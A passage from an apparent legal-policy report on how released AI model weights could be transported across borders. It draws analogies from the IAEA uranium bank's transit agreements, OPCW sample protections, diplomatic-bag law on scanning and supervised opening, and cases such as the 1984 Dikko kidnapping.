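These privileges have probably not become customary law, although it can be argued that they have because so many treaties repeat them. Organisations still negotiate them country by country, and governments still attach reservations to them, which would be odd if everyone already considered them binding. In any case, a new custodian of model weights could hardly cite state practice concerning itself, and it would have no claim on non-member countries without separate agreements.

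State cargo outside a bag falls under state immunity instead, the subject of a 2004 UN convention, and governments have sometimes seized it.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has had to solve this problem for the low-enriched uranium (LEU) it owns, the basic ingredient of fuel for most nuclear power plants. It keeps the LEU at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, as a last resort for member states that cannot buy uranium on the market or get it from another government. The guaranteed supply is meant to give countries less reason to build enrichment plants that could also make material for weapons. The agency's board approved the scheme in December 2010, and donors pledged about $150 million to set it up and run it until 2036.

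The bank holds something valuable for countries whose usual supplier has failed them, which is close to what a custodian of model weights would do. The store is small. Its 90 tonnes are typically enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three partial reloads (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*, 2021).

The agency first made an agreement with the host, Kazakhstan. That agreement, reproduced in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), repeats the 1959 agreement's immunities for the agency's property and sealed bags. Kazakhstan also may not obstruct the movement of that property and must complete border procedures as quickly as possible. In exchange, the agency must send Kazakhstan a list of the property at least 90 days before any import or export, and details of the means of transport and the border crossing at least 30 days before.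 Three arbitrators decide any dispute the two sides cannot settle.

These promises are generous, but they apply only within Kazakhstan, which is landlocked. Of its five land neighbours, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan are also landlocked and have not accepted the IAEA's privileges agreement. Russia and China have accepted it and have ocean ports. The other way out is across the Caspian Sea to Azerbaijan, which has not accepted the agreement, and then through Georgia, which accepted it only in October 2019.

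Trade law offers some help, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise each other's goods freedom of transit. But a member may restrict transit to protect its essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel upheld Russia's use of this exception to restrict Ukrainian road and rail cargo crossing Russia on its way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. A custodian moving nuclear material or an advanced AI model would therefore be unwise to rely on the transit rule.

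The agency therefore made a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, two months before it signed the one with Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA, Russia agreed to ensure the safe and secure transit of the agency's uranium and equipment to and from the bank. *FAOLEX's Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation*, a summary in the UN food agency's database of laws, adds that the agreement has no end date and that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, carries it out. The agreement could take effect only once the one with Kazakhstan did, and the agency must tell Russia immediately if the Kazakhstan agreement ends or is suspended.

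China signed a similar agreement on 5 April 2017. World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank* (2017) reports that it too covers journeys in both directions. The full text, published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021), shows how much China promised as a transit state and what rights it reserved.

China promises that the uranium and equipment will be free from any form of interference in transit, including removal of the agency's seals. It must make the necessary arrangements in good time and exempt the cargo from the restrictions and duties covered by the 1959 agreement. Either side can end the agreement, but only with two years' notice, so China could not lawfully cancel it during a dispute to stop a shipment.

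Other clauses leave China a good deal of control. The agency has to give at least three months' notice of each shipment and pay all the costs. China's atomic energy authority chooses the company that handles the transit. The shipper needs approval from the nuclear safety regulator and other authorities, and the whole journey is subject to Chinese law and those authorities' supervision. The two sides can settle disputes only by consultation. If the regulator took a very long time to approve a shipment, no one would have touched a seal, and the agency would have no arbitrator or court to turn to.

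The agreement also defines its cargo narrowly, as uranium owned by the agency, in a particular chemical form, enriched to a nominal 4.95% and meeting a named technical standard. Both sides must agree in writing to any other standard. Uranium specifications change slowly, so the narrow definition probably does little harm, but a transit agreement for model weights that named a file format or a type of drive could be out of date before anyone used it.

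Besides permission to transit, the agency needed carriers. In September 2018 it signed a contract with Tenex, a Russian nuclear trading company in the Rosatom group. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* reports that Tenex agreed to handle all the logistics for the Russian part of the route. According to Jawerth, the agency also made separate transport contracts with companies in China and Kazakhstan.

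The first delivery left France in September 2019. The IAEA's *The Journeys of the Two Shipments of Low-Enriched Uranium* (2020) describes its 7,400-kilometre trip. At a plant owned by the French company Orano, agency staff watched workers fill the cylinders and take samples for laboratory analysis. The 32 cylinders held 48 tonnes of uranium in total, and workers put each one into a protective steel package. Eight trucks took them to a port, and a ship carried them to Russia, where two agency officials met them. A train then carried them about 4,000 kilometres to Kazakhstan in roughly a week. Tenex handled the Russian stretch, and KTZ Express, a Kazakh company, handled the last stretch.

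Nobody removed the protective packages until the cylinders reached the Ulba plant. Staff there inspected the packages, checked for contamination and weighed the cylinders to confirm that they matched the contract. The agency recorded the delivery as complete by 17 October. In December, a second train filled the bank with another 42 tonnes from Russia, carried in 28 cylinders.

The second delivery was a weaker test of the legal arrangements than the first. Kazakhstan's national uranium company, Kazatomprom, had the material enriched in Russia and delivered it to the bank, where its representative signed the handover protocol with the agency. This suggests that Kazatomprom still owned the uranium during the train journey, which would make it an ordinary commercial shipment between neighbours. For the first delivery, from France, the agency signed the protocol with the operator of the store,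 which is consistent with the agency having owned the uranium in transit. If so, the transit agreements have protected one cargo of the agency's own uranium, and no such cargo has used the Chinese route.

Both deliveries went into the bank, and every government involved wanted them to arrive. The project's manager, Marta Ferrari, told Jawerth that the first had given the agency confidence that it could use the same route if a country asked for uranium. The interview appeared in December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The sanctions that followed made it harder for many of the countries that might one day need the bank to deal with Russian state companies and ports. No country appears to have drawn on the bank as of December 2026, so nobody knows whether Russia would let uranium through to a government it was in dispute with. China offers a second route out, so neither neighbour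 can block the bank on its own, though this would not help a country in dispute with both.

A different nuclear transit treaty did face a crisis when Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia, Hungary and Ukraine had signed it to allow nuclear fuel to move between Russia and Hungary across Ukrainian territory, and the University of Oregon's *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation, the Government of Hungary* reproduces the text. After the invasion, the railway route was no longer usable. In April 2022 Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, announced that fresh fuel had come by air instead, over Belarus, Poland and Slovakia. Poland and Slovakia let the cargo through even though they had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft weeks earlier. The treaty played no part in the delivery, which depended on governments along the new route agreeing to make an exception.

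Slow delivery is another weakness. The notice periods in the Kazakh and Chinese agreements can run at the same time, but with a journey of about four weeks, a delivery would still arrive about four months after the decision to send it. Power plant operators can plan around that because plants refuel at long intervals. If open AI models are only months behind the best closed ones, a closed model could lose most of its advantage before it arrived. A transit agreement for weights would need notice periods of days, and standing approvals that no regulator had to renew for each trip.

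Weights are easier to move than uranium. A ninety-tonne uranium cargo in steel cylinders has to go by rail and sea, while a drive fits in hand luggage on a scheduled flight. But a ban on removing seals protects uranium better than data, because uranium can't be copied and taking some out makes the cylinder lighter. For weights, the transit state would also have to promise not to connect the drive to any equipment or copy its contents.

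### Inspectors' samples under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The IAEA had to make its transit agreements one country at a time because most of its privileges are not in its founding treaty. By contrast, the states that wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention included protection in transit in the treaty package. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants and suspected sites, and may take samples away for analysis. A government that feared the results would have a motive to interfere with the samples on their way to the laboratory.

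Under Part II of the convention's Verification Annex, samples and approved equipment that inspectors carry in the inspected country are inviolable, subject to the convention's other provisions, and exempt from customs duties. When the team crosses another member state, its members have the immunities of diplomats in transit under Article 40, paragraph 1, of the 1961 convention. Their papers, samples and approved equipment keep the protection they had in the inspected country. Every state that joins accepts these rules without a separate agreement on privileges, and may not make a reservation to the annex that is incompatible with the convention's object and purpose. The United Nations counted 193 parties in 2025, nearly twice as many as have accepted the IAEA's agreement.

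The protection covers named kinds of object because inspectors are carrying them, whether or not they have a seal, a label or a courier's letter. This avoids disputes over whether a vial of soil is an article for official use. A custodian's founding treaty could protect storage devices carrying released weights in the same way, but it would not bind countries that are not parties to it. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the chemical weapons convention. A new treaty on AI would start with far more non-parties, and some of them might have a strong interest in the weights being carried.

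The annex also deals with part of the airspace problem by requiring each member to give the OPCW a standing diplomatic clearance number for chartered aircraft carrying inspectors and their equipment into and out of its territory. The agency can then file a flight plan without negotiating permission each time. The clearance covers only the country being inspected and gives no general right to fly over others. A custodian would want its members to issue such clearances for overflight as well.

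In August 2013 a United Nations team that included OPCW experts carried samples through a third state. The team collected them after the sarin attack near Damascus, crossed into Lebanon by road and flew from Beirut to the Netherlands. The annex did not strictly govern the trip, because Syria had not yet joined the convention and the team was working under UN authority. Lebanon also had no evident reason to stop the team.

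Inspectors carry samples back to the organisation's own laboratory or to others it has approved, and the samples are of little use to a country on the way. Released weights would travel outward to a single government, and a transit state might want to copy them or to keep that government from getting them. The annex protects objects only while inspectors carry them, so if the custodian's staff handed the drive to the beneficiary's officials halfway, a clause copied from the annex would stop applying. Protection for the rest of the journey would then depend on the beneficiary's own diplomatic bag.

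## The dispute over scanning and supervised opening

A beneficiary that sends weights home in its own diplomatic bag relies on one sentence in Article 27, which forbids the receiving state to open or detain the bag but does not mention X-rays, metal detectors or dogs. Governments disagree about whether officials may examine a bag without opening it and whether they may ask the sending state to open a suspect one. They explained their views most fully in the 1980s, when the International Law Commission was drafting more detailed rules on couriers and bags.

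### The draft articles of 1989

The United Nations General Assembly asked for those rules in December 1976. The International Law Commission (1992) says it began work in 1977 and put Yankov in charge of the drafting in 1979. He wanted one set of rules for all official bags, whether they served embassies, consulates or delegations to international organisations. By 1986 the commission had 33 provisional articles, but its members could not agree on Article 28, on protecting the bag. They put the disputed phrases in square brackets and asked governments which ones to keep.

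The commission's project began as a way to strengthen the bag's protection, but after the London shooting and the Stansted kidnapping of 1984, many governments worried more about abuse. Denza adds that a 1987 conference on drug trafficking drew the commission's attention to the danger of smuggling in bags.

The commission adopted its final text of 32 articles in the summer of 1989. Draft Article 28 makes the diplomatic bag "inviolable wherever it may be" and "exempt from examination directly or through electronic or other technical devices". According to the commentary, most members thought the second phrase was necessary because new equipment could reveal confidential contents and only the most developed states had such equipment. Officials may still look at the outside of a package to check that it is a diplomatic bag.

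The commentary also allows sniffer dogs if officials suspect that a bag contains narcotics. A dog can signal that drugs are present without revealing anything about the documents beside them. The Nordic governments had complained that the wording was broad enough to exclude dogs, but the commission kept the wording and put the exception only in the commentary. Police forces now train dogs to find hidden storage devices by smell. Using one to pick out a bag containing a drive would go beyond the exception, which is limited to narcotics.

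The draft gives consular bags less protection than diplomatic bags, as the 1963 convention does, but it lets transit states as well as receiving states ask for a supervised opening. Australia said no government was known to use consular bags, so the change may matter little in practice.

An optional protocol would have applied the articles to the bags of international organisations "of a universal character". It would have been of limited use to a custodian of model weights because, as the commission describes it, it covered an organisation's communications with its own offices and with other organisations, but not deliveries to a beneficiary state. Britain had warned that including organisations at all would badly damage the draft's chances of wide acceptance.

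The commission recommended an international conference to turn the articles into a treaty, but it never took place. Denza reports that only a few states favoured a treaty that largely standardised bags at the higher, diplomatic level of protection. The General Assembly deadlocked in 1992, postponed the subject for three years, and stopped considering it in 1995, noting that states might codify the subject "at an appropriate time in the future". Denza says the effort failed because the commission never settled whether uniform rules were needed, despite steady criticism from governments. Several Western governments argued that the existing conventions deliberately gave some bags less protection because their contents were likely to be less sensitive.

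Governments also disliked the extra privileges that the draft gave couriers, such as inviolable hotel rooms. The Assembly's decision not to take the draft further is therefore poor evidence that states rejected the ban on scanning, though it does mean that the ban binds no state as a treaty rule.

### What governments said in 1988

The International Law Commission's *Comments and observations received from Governments* (1988) contains the views of 29 states on the bracketed draft. By a rough count, thirteen argued against electronic scanning of diplomatic bags, nine would have allowed it in some form, and seven took no clear position. About two-thirds would have accepted supervised opening or return of diplomatic bags, though some attached strict conditions.

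| Government | Electronic scanning of a diplomatic bag | Supervised opening or return of a diplomatic bag |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, France | Already unlawful | Against |
| Soviet Union, Bulgaria | The new text should ban it expressly | Against |
| Brazil, Czechoslovakia, New Zealand | The new text should ban it expressly | In favour |
| Spain, Yugoslavia | Against, because it could expose secrets | In favour |
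| Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden | Undecided, but dogs are acceptable | In favour |
| Switzerland | Metal detectors are lawful; X-rays only on serious suspicion of danger | Only on serious suspicion of danger |
| West Germany | Only with the sending state's consent | Only with consent and in cases of serious danger |
| Britain, Italy, Netherlands | Already lawful, if it does not reveal the correspondence | In favour |

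These replies are a skewed sample. Twenty-one of the 29 governments were European, Cameroon was the only African state to reply, and Thailand was the only Asian one. Neither the United States nor China replied. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2078th meeting* (1988), the Algerian member, Ahmed Mahiou, said that 29 replies were too few to show the world community's opinion. The replies are still useful for their reasoning, and because a government that tells the United Nations what the law is will find it awkward to argue the opposite later.

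### The case against scanning

The main objection is that scanning lets officials learn what is in a bag without breaking the seal, which defeats the purpose of keeping it shut. Higgins notes that some call scanning "constructive opening". In the International Law Commission's compilation, Australia said that Article 27 already prevented any examination, including by X-ray, and that it believed this view was generally accepted. It suspected that better machines might one day read some of a bag's contents, and it had formally objected to another government's preliminary decision to X-ray bags. New Zealand did not screen other countries' bags and refused to let foreign governments screen its own.

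A state can have reasons to object to scanning even if its bags contain nothing illegal. Higgins points out that a scan might reveal what types of cipher a government uses. The Soviet Union argued that the equipment could damage material such as microfilm.

Bulgaria and Yugoslavia objected that scanning would favour technically advanced states, because states without the machines could not retaliate in kind. This argument is weaker today for simple X-rays, since most international airports have the equipment. It still has force for more advanced imaging, which a rich country's intelligence service may have without a poor country's embassy knowing the technology exists.

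France argued that if a scan looked suspicious, the receiving state could only open the bag or return it, and that both seemed to contravene Article 27. This slightly overstates the problem, because the receiving state could also protest or expel the diplomats responsible. But a blurred image is weak evidence for an expulsion, so officials who had scanned a bag would be under pressure to open it.

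Yuri Barsegov, the Soviet member of the International Law Commission, doubted that any limits on scanning would hold. Supporters of scanning proposed to allow it only on suspicion, and only with machines that could not read documents. According to the commission's records, Barsegov replied that once governments had the right to scan, calls for self-restraint would be "merely pious talk". He said technology was developing so fast that no one could establish whether officials had read a document during a scan. The sending state would therefore have to trust those officials to obey the limits.

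Nelson also concludes that Article 27 rules out examination by scanners or dogs, but thinks governments should reconsider the rule to curb abuse. She cites a 1988 US State Department study that called the bag absolutely inviolable under the existing rules.

### The British view

Sir John Freeland, legal adviser to the Foreign Office, took the opposite view in his evidence to the House of Commons committee that examined the 1984 shooting. Higgins, who advised the committee, reports that Freeland thought scanning was lawful on balance. Article 27 forbids officials to open or detain a bag, but does not give it full inviolability. On this reading, officials do not breach the article by examining a bag from outside with equipment or dogs.

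The British government nevertheless said that it did not scan bags and did not want to. A scan can show that something is wrong, but officials would often have to open the bag to find out what, and smugglers can disguise an object's shape. Britain also had to consider what other governments would do to its own bags in return.

By 1988 Britain had proposed to the International Law Commission that a state should scan a bag only when it had good reason to suspect that particular bag. The scan must not reveal the contents of communications, and a representative of the sending state should have the chance to attend. If the sending state objected, it could have the bag back unexamined. Italy had told every embassy in Rome that it considered scanning lawful, provided nobody could read the correspondence.

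The British reading fits the convention's wording well. The convention describes embassy buildings, documents and correspondence as inviolable, but does not use that word for the bag, as even France acknowledged. However, the correspondence inside stays inviolable while it travels, so Britain and Italy had to accept that a scan must not reveal its contents. Whether a scan is lawful therefore depends on what the machine can detect, which the sending state usually cannot check.

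An ordinary X-ray shows the outline of a drive but not the data stored on it. Scanning a bag that held model weights would therefore probably pass the British test. It could still do harm, because officials would learn which of several identical bags held the drive.

Some governments also reserved the right to act in an emergency. Britain told the commission that the treaty rules exist alongside each state's right of self-defence and duty to protect life. Australia, which opposed both scanning and supervised opening, said that if a flagrant and intolerable breach was under way, a state could take appropriate action and have it excused afterwards. A transit government might try to use this argument against a model it regarded as a cyberweapon. It would struggle, at least under the strict test Freeland applied to forced entry into embassies, which requires an instant and overwhelming need that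 leaves no time for deliberation. A disconnected drive in a sealed box would hardly create such a need. Higgins doubts that the international law of self-defence applies at all to violence by one state's representatives inside another.

### Opening a suspect bag or sending it back

Brazil opposed any scanning of diplomatic bags but would have allowed supervised opening on serious suspicion. It told the International Law Commission that supervised opening would balance security and confidentiality better than scanning. Spain agreed, because modern detection equipment could expose secrets that the convention protects. With supervised opening, the sending state at least knows about the examination and can refuse it.

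Opponents thought governments would misuse the power. Australia considered it more likely to lead to abuse than to do general good, and West Germany feared that reciprocal action would escalate and could permanently disrupt courier traffic. West Germany therefore wanted officials to make a request only if they suspected a serious danger to public security or to people, and only after giving the sending state a chance to dispel the suspicion. It also complained that states fairly often gave unconvincing technical reasons for long delays, so a government could already hold up a bag without claiming any right to open it.

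Governments also disagreed about whether transit states should have the power. Britain and the Netherlands thought they should. Spain replied that a bag with a courier poses no danger to a country it only crosses, and Cameroon, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia also wanted to deny transit states the power or at least restrict it. In the commission's debate, Barsegov warned that a transit state could use it to decide whether another government could communicate freely with its own embassies. This is the more serious risk for a shipment of model weights, because a country on the route could turn the drive back without touching it by demanding an opening that it knew the beneficiary would refuse.

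Yankov had offered the commission one version of Article 28 that allowed supervised opening of every kind of bag. International Law Commission records show that Mahiou supported it, as did Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone, who strongly opposed scanning but thought states would reject a text with no inspection. The commission instead limited supervised opening to consular bags, a compromise it hoped more states would accept. Its commentary adds that two governments may agree on a different arrangement.

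Most governments that favoured supervised opening of diplomatic bags were asking for a new rule, so their support does not show that the right already exists. Italy came closest to claiming an existing right when it called the distinction between diplomatic and consular bags obsolete in practice. The 1987 *Restatement* of foreign relations law, an influential American legal handbook, also stated that officials could have a suspect diplomatic bag opened under supervision or returned. But Nelson traces this statement to the commission's provisional draft of 1986, written before it had decided whether the rule would cover diplomatic bags.

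### Reservations, and how other states can use them

A few states had already claimed the right. When Libya joined the 1961 convention in 1977, it entered a reservation allowing it to ask for a supervised opening if it had "strong doubts" about a bag's contents, much as the consular rule allows.

Under the general law of treaties, a reservation applies in both directions between the state that makes it and a state that accepts it. Britain had not objected to Libya's reservation, which it thought compatible with the purpose of the convention and similar to both the older custom and the amendment Britain had backed in 1961. In April 1984 Britain could therefore have asked the Libyans leaving London to open their bags, although Libya had never made such a request itself. Higgins reports that Freeland confirmed this to the committee and agreed that the decision not to search was political rather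 than legal.

Even so, the reservation gave Britain only the right to ask for the bags to be opened. If Libya had refused, the bags would have gone back to the Bureau in London. Britain could therefore have stopped the contents from leaving the country, but could not have forced anyone to reveal them.

Nelson lists similar reservations by Kuwait (1969), Saudi Arabia (1981), Qatar (1986) and Yemen (1986), all in force at the end of 1987, alongside Bahrain's broader claim to open bags itself. Neither Libya nor any of these states was among the 29 that sent comments in 1988, so the replies omit the governments that had gone furthest in claiming a right to inspect. States can withdraw reservations, so anyone planning a route today would have to check the United Nations' current list for each country along the route.

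If Qatar's reservation is still in force, Qatar could ask a courier changing planes in Doha with a drive to open the bag. Like Bahrain, Qatar could argue that its reservation also limits its obligations toward bags in transit. The beneficiary could refuse to open the bag, but the drive would then go back to the custodian's city.

The danger is different if the beneficiary itself has made such a reservation. If Kuwait's embassy collected weights from a custodian, a host country that had not objected to Kuwait's reservation could use it to ask for a supervised opening at the airport. If Kuwait refused, the drive would go back to the embassy. A beneficiary in this position would do well to withdraw its reservation, or get the host's written promise not to rely on it, before collecting any weights.

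Objecting also has a drawback for the other state, since the reciprocal right, as Higgins describes it, belongs to states that have not objected. In 1983 Australia objected to several reservations of this kind. Its objections helped defend the principle that bags stay shut, but would have made it hard for Australia to ask for an opening under those reservations. Britain did not object to Libya's reservation, which did not help defend the principle but would have made it easier for Britain to ask for a Libyan bag to be opened.

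### Where practice settled

Denza concluded in 2020 that draft Article 28 and its commentary correctly reflected how state practice had developed since the convention took effect. On her account, electronic scanning is not permitted, but officials may use sniffer dogs if they suspect narcotics. She thinks the draft articles as a whole have had only limited influence, but that Article 28 helped to settle the scanning question. Her judgement carries particular weight because she seems to have changed her mind. Nelson cites the 1976 edition of her textbook for the view that the convention did not prohibit scientific methods of detection that leave the bag closed.

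The 1988 replies suggest that the legal position is less settled than that. Britain gave practical and political reasons for not scanning bags, and four years later it still maintained that scanning was lawful. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of a customary ban. Unless Britain, Italy and the Netherlands have since changed their legal position, a sender has better grounds for expecting them not to scan its bags than for claiming that scanning would be unlawful.

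At airports, the practical question may be whether any airline will carry an unscreened bag. Austria argued in 1988 that nobody could force airlines to take that risk. Switzerland thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to accept a package without any check, and regarded metal detectors as lawful for bags sent by air. The Netherlands said that a courier could refuse an examination, but that the courier and the bag might then be unable to continue by that route. An airline that refuses to load a bag has not opened it, and if the courier keeps hold of it, nobody has detained it either, so the bag could miss its flight without any breach of the sending state's rights.

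Many airport scanners now produce a three-dimensional image of a bag's contents, which reveals far more than a metal detector did in 1988. A government that accepted metal detectors for bags then did not necessarily accept the scanners that replaced them. A beneficiary would be wise to agree with the airline and the airport authority, before the courier leaves, that the bag will not be scanned. France accepted electronic checks on the courier but not on the bag, a distinction that may help in such talks.

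### Secret examination

Official statements are weakest as evidence of what governments do in secret. A government that covertly scans foreign bags loses nothing by publicly supporting a ban, and may gain if the ban makes other states less careful. Some governments openly defended scanning in 1988, but the others' opposition does not show that their intelligence services refrained from scanning or opening foreign bags.

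The commission recognised part of this problem. Its commentary explains the ban on detention partly by the suspicion that officials might examine a bag without permission while holding it. A scan leaves the seal intact, so the sending state may have only a delay to complain about. Denza writes that as governments send fewer sensitive messages by bag, concern about covert opening has given way to concern about the interception and leaking of electronic messages. That would explain why states argue less about bags than they did in the 1980s, but it does not show that bags have become safer. If governments began to send model weights in them, intelligence services would again have a strong reason to look inside.

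## Cases of abused and opened bags

Governments rarely announce that they have opened a diplomatic bag, and most of the known cases became public because of a noise, a witness or a public quarrel. The best-documented case is the Dikko affair of July 1984, although the crates that British officials opened were not legally diplomatic bags.

### The Dikko affair

Umaru Dikko was Nigeria's transport minister until the army seized power at the end of 1983, when he fled to London. The new rulers accused him of stealing $1 billion of public money, which he denied, according to the BBC's *The foiled Nigerian kidnap plot*.

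At about 12.25 pm on 5 July 1984, kidnappers forced Dikko into a van outside his home in Bayswater. His assistant saw it and told the police by 12.40. The next day the Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, told the House of Commons what followed, in a statement printed in Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The police thought the kidnappers might try to take Dikko abroad, so they put a special watch on the ports. At about 4 pm two large crates reached Stansted airport for loading onto a Nigerian Airways cargo aircraft. A minister told the House of Lords, also in Hansard, that the crates were going to the Ministry of External Affairs in Lagos. He understood that one attaché and two chauffeurs from the Nigerian high commission (the equivalent of an embassy between Commonwealth countries) were at the airport.

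Charles David Morrow, a customs officer on duty that day, later told the BBC that the people delivering the crates did not want them listed on the aircraft's cargo manifest. The attaché, Okon Edet, showed Morrow his passport and said the crates were diplomatic cargo containing documents. Nobody on duty had dealt with a diplomatic bag before. While Morrow was checking the procedure, a colleague told him about the police alert. Morrow saw that each crate was big enough to hold a man, and he phoned the Foreign Office.

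In his account, the crates did not qualify as diplomatic bags because they lacked the right marks and had no accredited courier with the right papers. Brittan gave Parliament the same two reasons. The missing marks are the stronger reason, because a diplomatic bag can travel without a courier.

One MP, Greville Janner, asked whether the crates had carried the words "diplomatic property". Brittan did not answer directly, and said only that they lacked the visible markings a diplomatic bag normally has. If the crates did carry those words, Nigeria could have argued that this was sufficient marking, because the convention does not prescribe any particular wording. But according to Brittan, the high commission never claimed that the crates were diplomatic bags.

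The cargo manager levered the lid off the first crate and found two men inside, both conscious. He parked a forklift with its forks across the top to keep them there. The police arrived about half an hour later and opened the second crate. It held Dikko, unconscious with a tube in his throat, and an anaesthetist with drugs and syringes.

Accounts differ on the diplomat's role. Morrow remembers Edet standing beside him when the lid was lifted, then running a few yards across the tarmac before stopping. Brittan said that Edet was present after the crates were opened and did not impede the inspection. A later parliamentary report, quoted by Higgins, mentions a Nigerian official who had a diplomatic passport but no diplomatic status in Britain, accompanied the crates and did not protest. These differences do not affect the legal result, because customs officers may open ordinary cargo without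 a diplomat's presence or consent.

Brittan reported 17 arrests, though the later report gives 27. Meanwhile, Nigeria had recalled a British Caledonian airliner to Lagos, where military police surrounded it. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, told the Commons on 9 July that Nigeria had held the aircraft, its crew and its passengers from 5 to 7 July. According to Hansard, he said Nigeria had given no sufficient reason for this, and it continued to deny any part in the kidnapping.

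Howe also asked Nigeria to let the police interview high commission staff, but Nigeria refused. According to Hansard, he announced on 12 July that three Israelis and a Nigerian faced charges of kidnapping and of administering drugs. He gave Edet and a counsellor, Peter Oyedele, seven days to leave the country. Nigeria recalled its high commissioner. The four men went to prison, and the two countries did not fully restore relations for two years.

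### If the crates had been properly marked

Ministers never had to decide whether to open a correctly marked crate with a kidnapped man inside. During Brittan's statement, the MP Ivan Lawrence asked him to confirm that officials could never have opened the crates if the crates had been correctly marked. Brittan left the point to the investigation. Three days later another MP, George Robertson, asked Howe to assure him that officials would open even properly labelled baggage if they suspected a person was inside. Howe strongly hinted that they would, replying that the government had regarded evidence of danger to a human life as "of the utmost importance" and always would, but he gave no legal justification.

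Britain would have had options other than breaking a seal. It could have asked the high commissioner to consent to opening the crates, since a sending state may always open its own bag. If he had refused, officials could have grounded the aircraft. But holding the crates would arguably have been detention, which Article 27 also forbids, and Dikko might have died while the two governments argued.

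Sending the crates back to their place of origin, as the consular rule provides, would have been worse, because that could have meant returning them to the high commission, which the police could not enter. The convention's usual remedies, expelling diplomats or breaking off relations, would have come too late to help the man in the crate.

The remaining option was to open the crates and defend the decision afterwards. Self-defence would have been an awkward justification. Freeland, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, thought it could cover attacks on a state's own people, but Dikko was a Nigerian visitor.

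A duty to protect life fits the facts better. Britain had promised in the European Convention on Human Rights to protect the life and liberty of everyone within its jurisdiction, whatever their nationality. International law also lets a state plead necessity when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The plea fails if the breach seriously harms an essential interest of the other state. Opening a crate in front of an attaché without reading any papers inside would have done little harm to Nigeria's communications.

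The main objection is that the convention's drafters deliberately left out exceptions for obvious abuse. Higgins adds that the convention provides its own remedies, so a serious breach by one state does not release the other from its duties. The Foreign Office was less strict. It told MPs, in a memorandum reprinted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearm Felonies by Foreign Diplomats* (1985), that the convention had to be read alongside other rules of international law, including those on countermeasures and self-defence. It added that any government using countermeasures would have to show the greatest restraint.

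Even if the crates at Stansted had been marked as diplomatic bags, the case for opening them would have been strong. A witness had seen the kidnapping, the crates were the right size, and no other lawful step was likely to save Dikko in time. A host country that wanted to stop a drive containing model weights could hardly use the same argument, because there would be no identified victim and the country could raise its objections with the custodian before the release.

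### A trunk in Rome

The closest real case to a marked crate with a man inside happened in Rome in 1964. The MP Eldon Griffiths described it to the Commons in May 1984 (Hansard, *searching of diplomatic bags*). Italian police heard muffled thumping from a diplomatic trunk belonging to the Egyptian embassy and had it opened. They found an Israeli, Mordecai Louk, inside, gagged and drugged, on his way to Cairo. The trunk had a leather lining, a chair, and clamps for the ankles and head. It was so worn that Griffiths thought the Egyptians must have used it for this purpose before.

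Griffiths told the story at second hand, twenty years later, and did not explain what legal ground the police relied on. Italy did not join the 1961 convention until 1969, so its duties in 1964 came from customary law. Even the older custom of challenging suspect bags probably gave the police no clear right to force the trunk open without Egypt's consent. The case is therefore a weak legal precedent, but it suggests that police who hear a prisoner inside a bag will open it before checking whether the law allows it.

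### The Libyan bags

Just over two months before the Dikko affair, Britain had let suspect bags leave London untouched. On 17 April 1984, shots from the Libyan People's Bureau killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Britain asked Libya to order everyone out of the Bureau and allow a search, but Libya refused. Higgins reports that crowds demonstrated outside the British embassy in Tripoli and that Libya arrested some British citizens. On 22 April Britain announced that it was breaking off relations, and the people in the Bureau left on 27 April.

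When the occupants of the Libyan People's Bureau in London left the building in April 1984, police questioned them and searched them electronically before establishing which of them were diplomats. The Foreign Office later defended this as necessary to protect the officers involved. But police neither opened nor scanned the bags that left with the occupants. Janner told the Commons that the government could have stopped the weapon that killed Constable Yvonne Fletcher from leaving in a bag, but since nobody examined the bags, nobody knows whether it was in one.

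Because of Libya's own reservation to the convention, Britain could at least have asked for the bags to be opened, although the press generally assumed that the convention had left it no choice. Brittan explained the decision to MPs in June, according to Hansard. He called such reservations "intensely undesirable" and said that Britain respected other countries' bags in order to protect its own.

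Britain treated the two cases differently partly because the crates at Stansted had no marks and so had a different legal status. The stakes also differed. A quick search at Stansted could save a life. A search in April could at best have produced evidence against people who were leaving anyway, and British diplomats and thousands of other Britons were still in Libya. A government deciding whether to interfere with a drive containing model weights would probably weigh the possible gain against its own exposure in the same way.

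### Why Britain did not seek to amend the convention

Some MPs wanted Parliament to act alone. Griffiths proposed a clause that would have let police hold an incoming bag and ask a county court judge for a warrant, if they had grounds to believe it contained firearms, ammunition or bomb materials. An embassy official would first have had the chance to open it. With a warrant, the police would have examined the bag from outside, using X-rays or similar methods, and opened it only if they were still suspicious. The embassy could have avoided this by taking the bag out of the country.

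According to Hansard, Griffiths accepted that his clause would put British law in conflict with the treaty. Janner replied that if the rules needed changing, the countries that had made them would have to change them together. The clause did not become law.

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee then examined whether Britain should seek to amend the convention. The options included supervised opening of suspect bags, electronic scanning, and an end to the inviolability of buildings used for state terrorism. In its report of December 1984, the committee concluded that amendment was virtually impossible and might not be in Britain's interest.

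The Foreign Office had given several reasons against amending the convention, which the Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted. The convention has no amendment procedure, and under the general law of treaties an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so Libya could have refused a new rule on searches and kept the old one. Friendly governments also warned that reopening the convention would endanger Western European interests. Most governments seemed to care more about the security of their own messages than about abuse of the bag.

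Howe told the committee he was certain that if an amendment allowed supervised opening of bags, the governments most likely to smuggle weapons would use that right against British bags, with or without good cause. British diplomats most needed secure communications in those same countries. An amendment meant to catch smugglers might therefore have exposed British secrets without stopping much smuggling.

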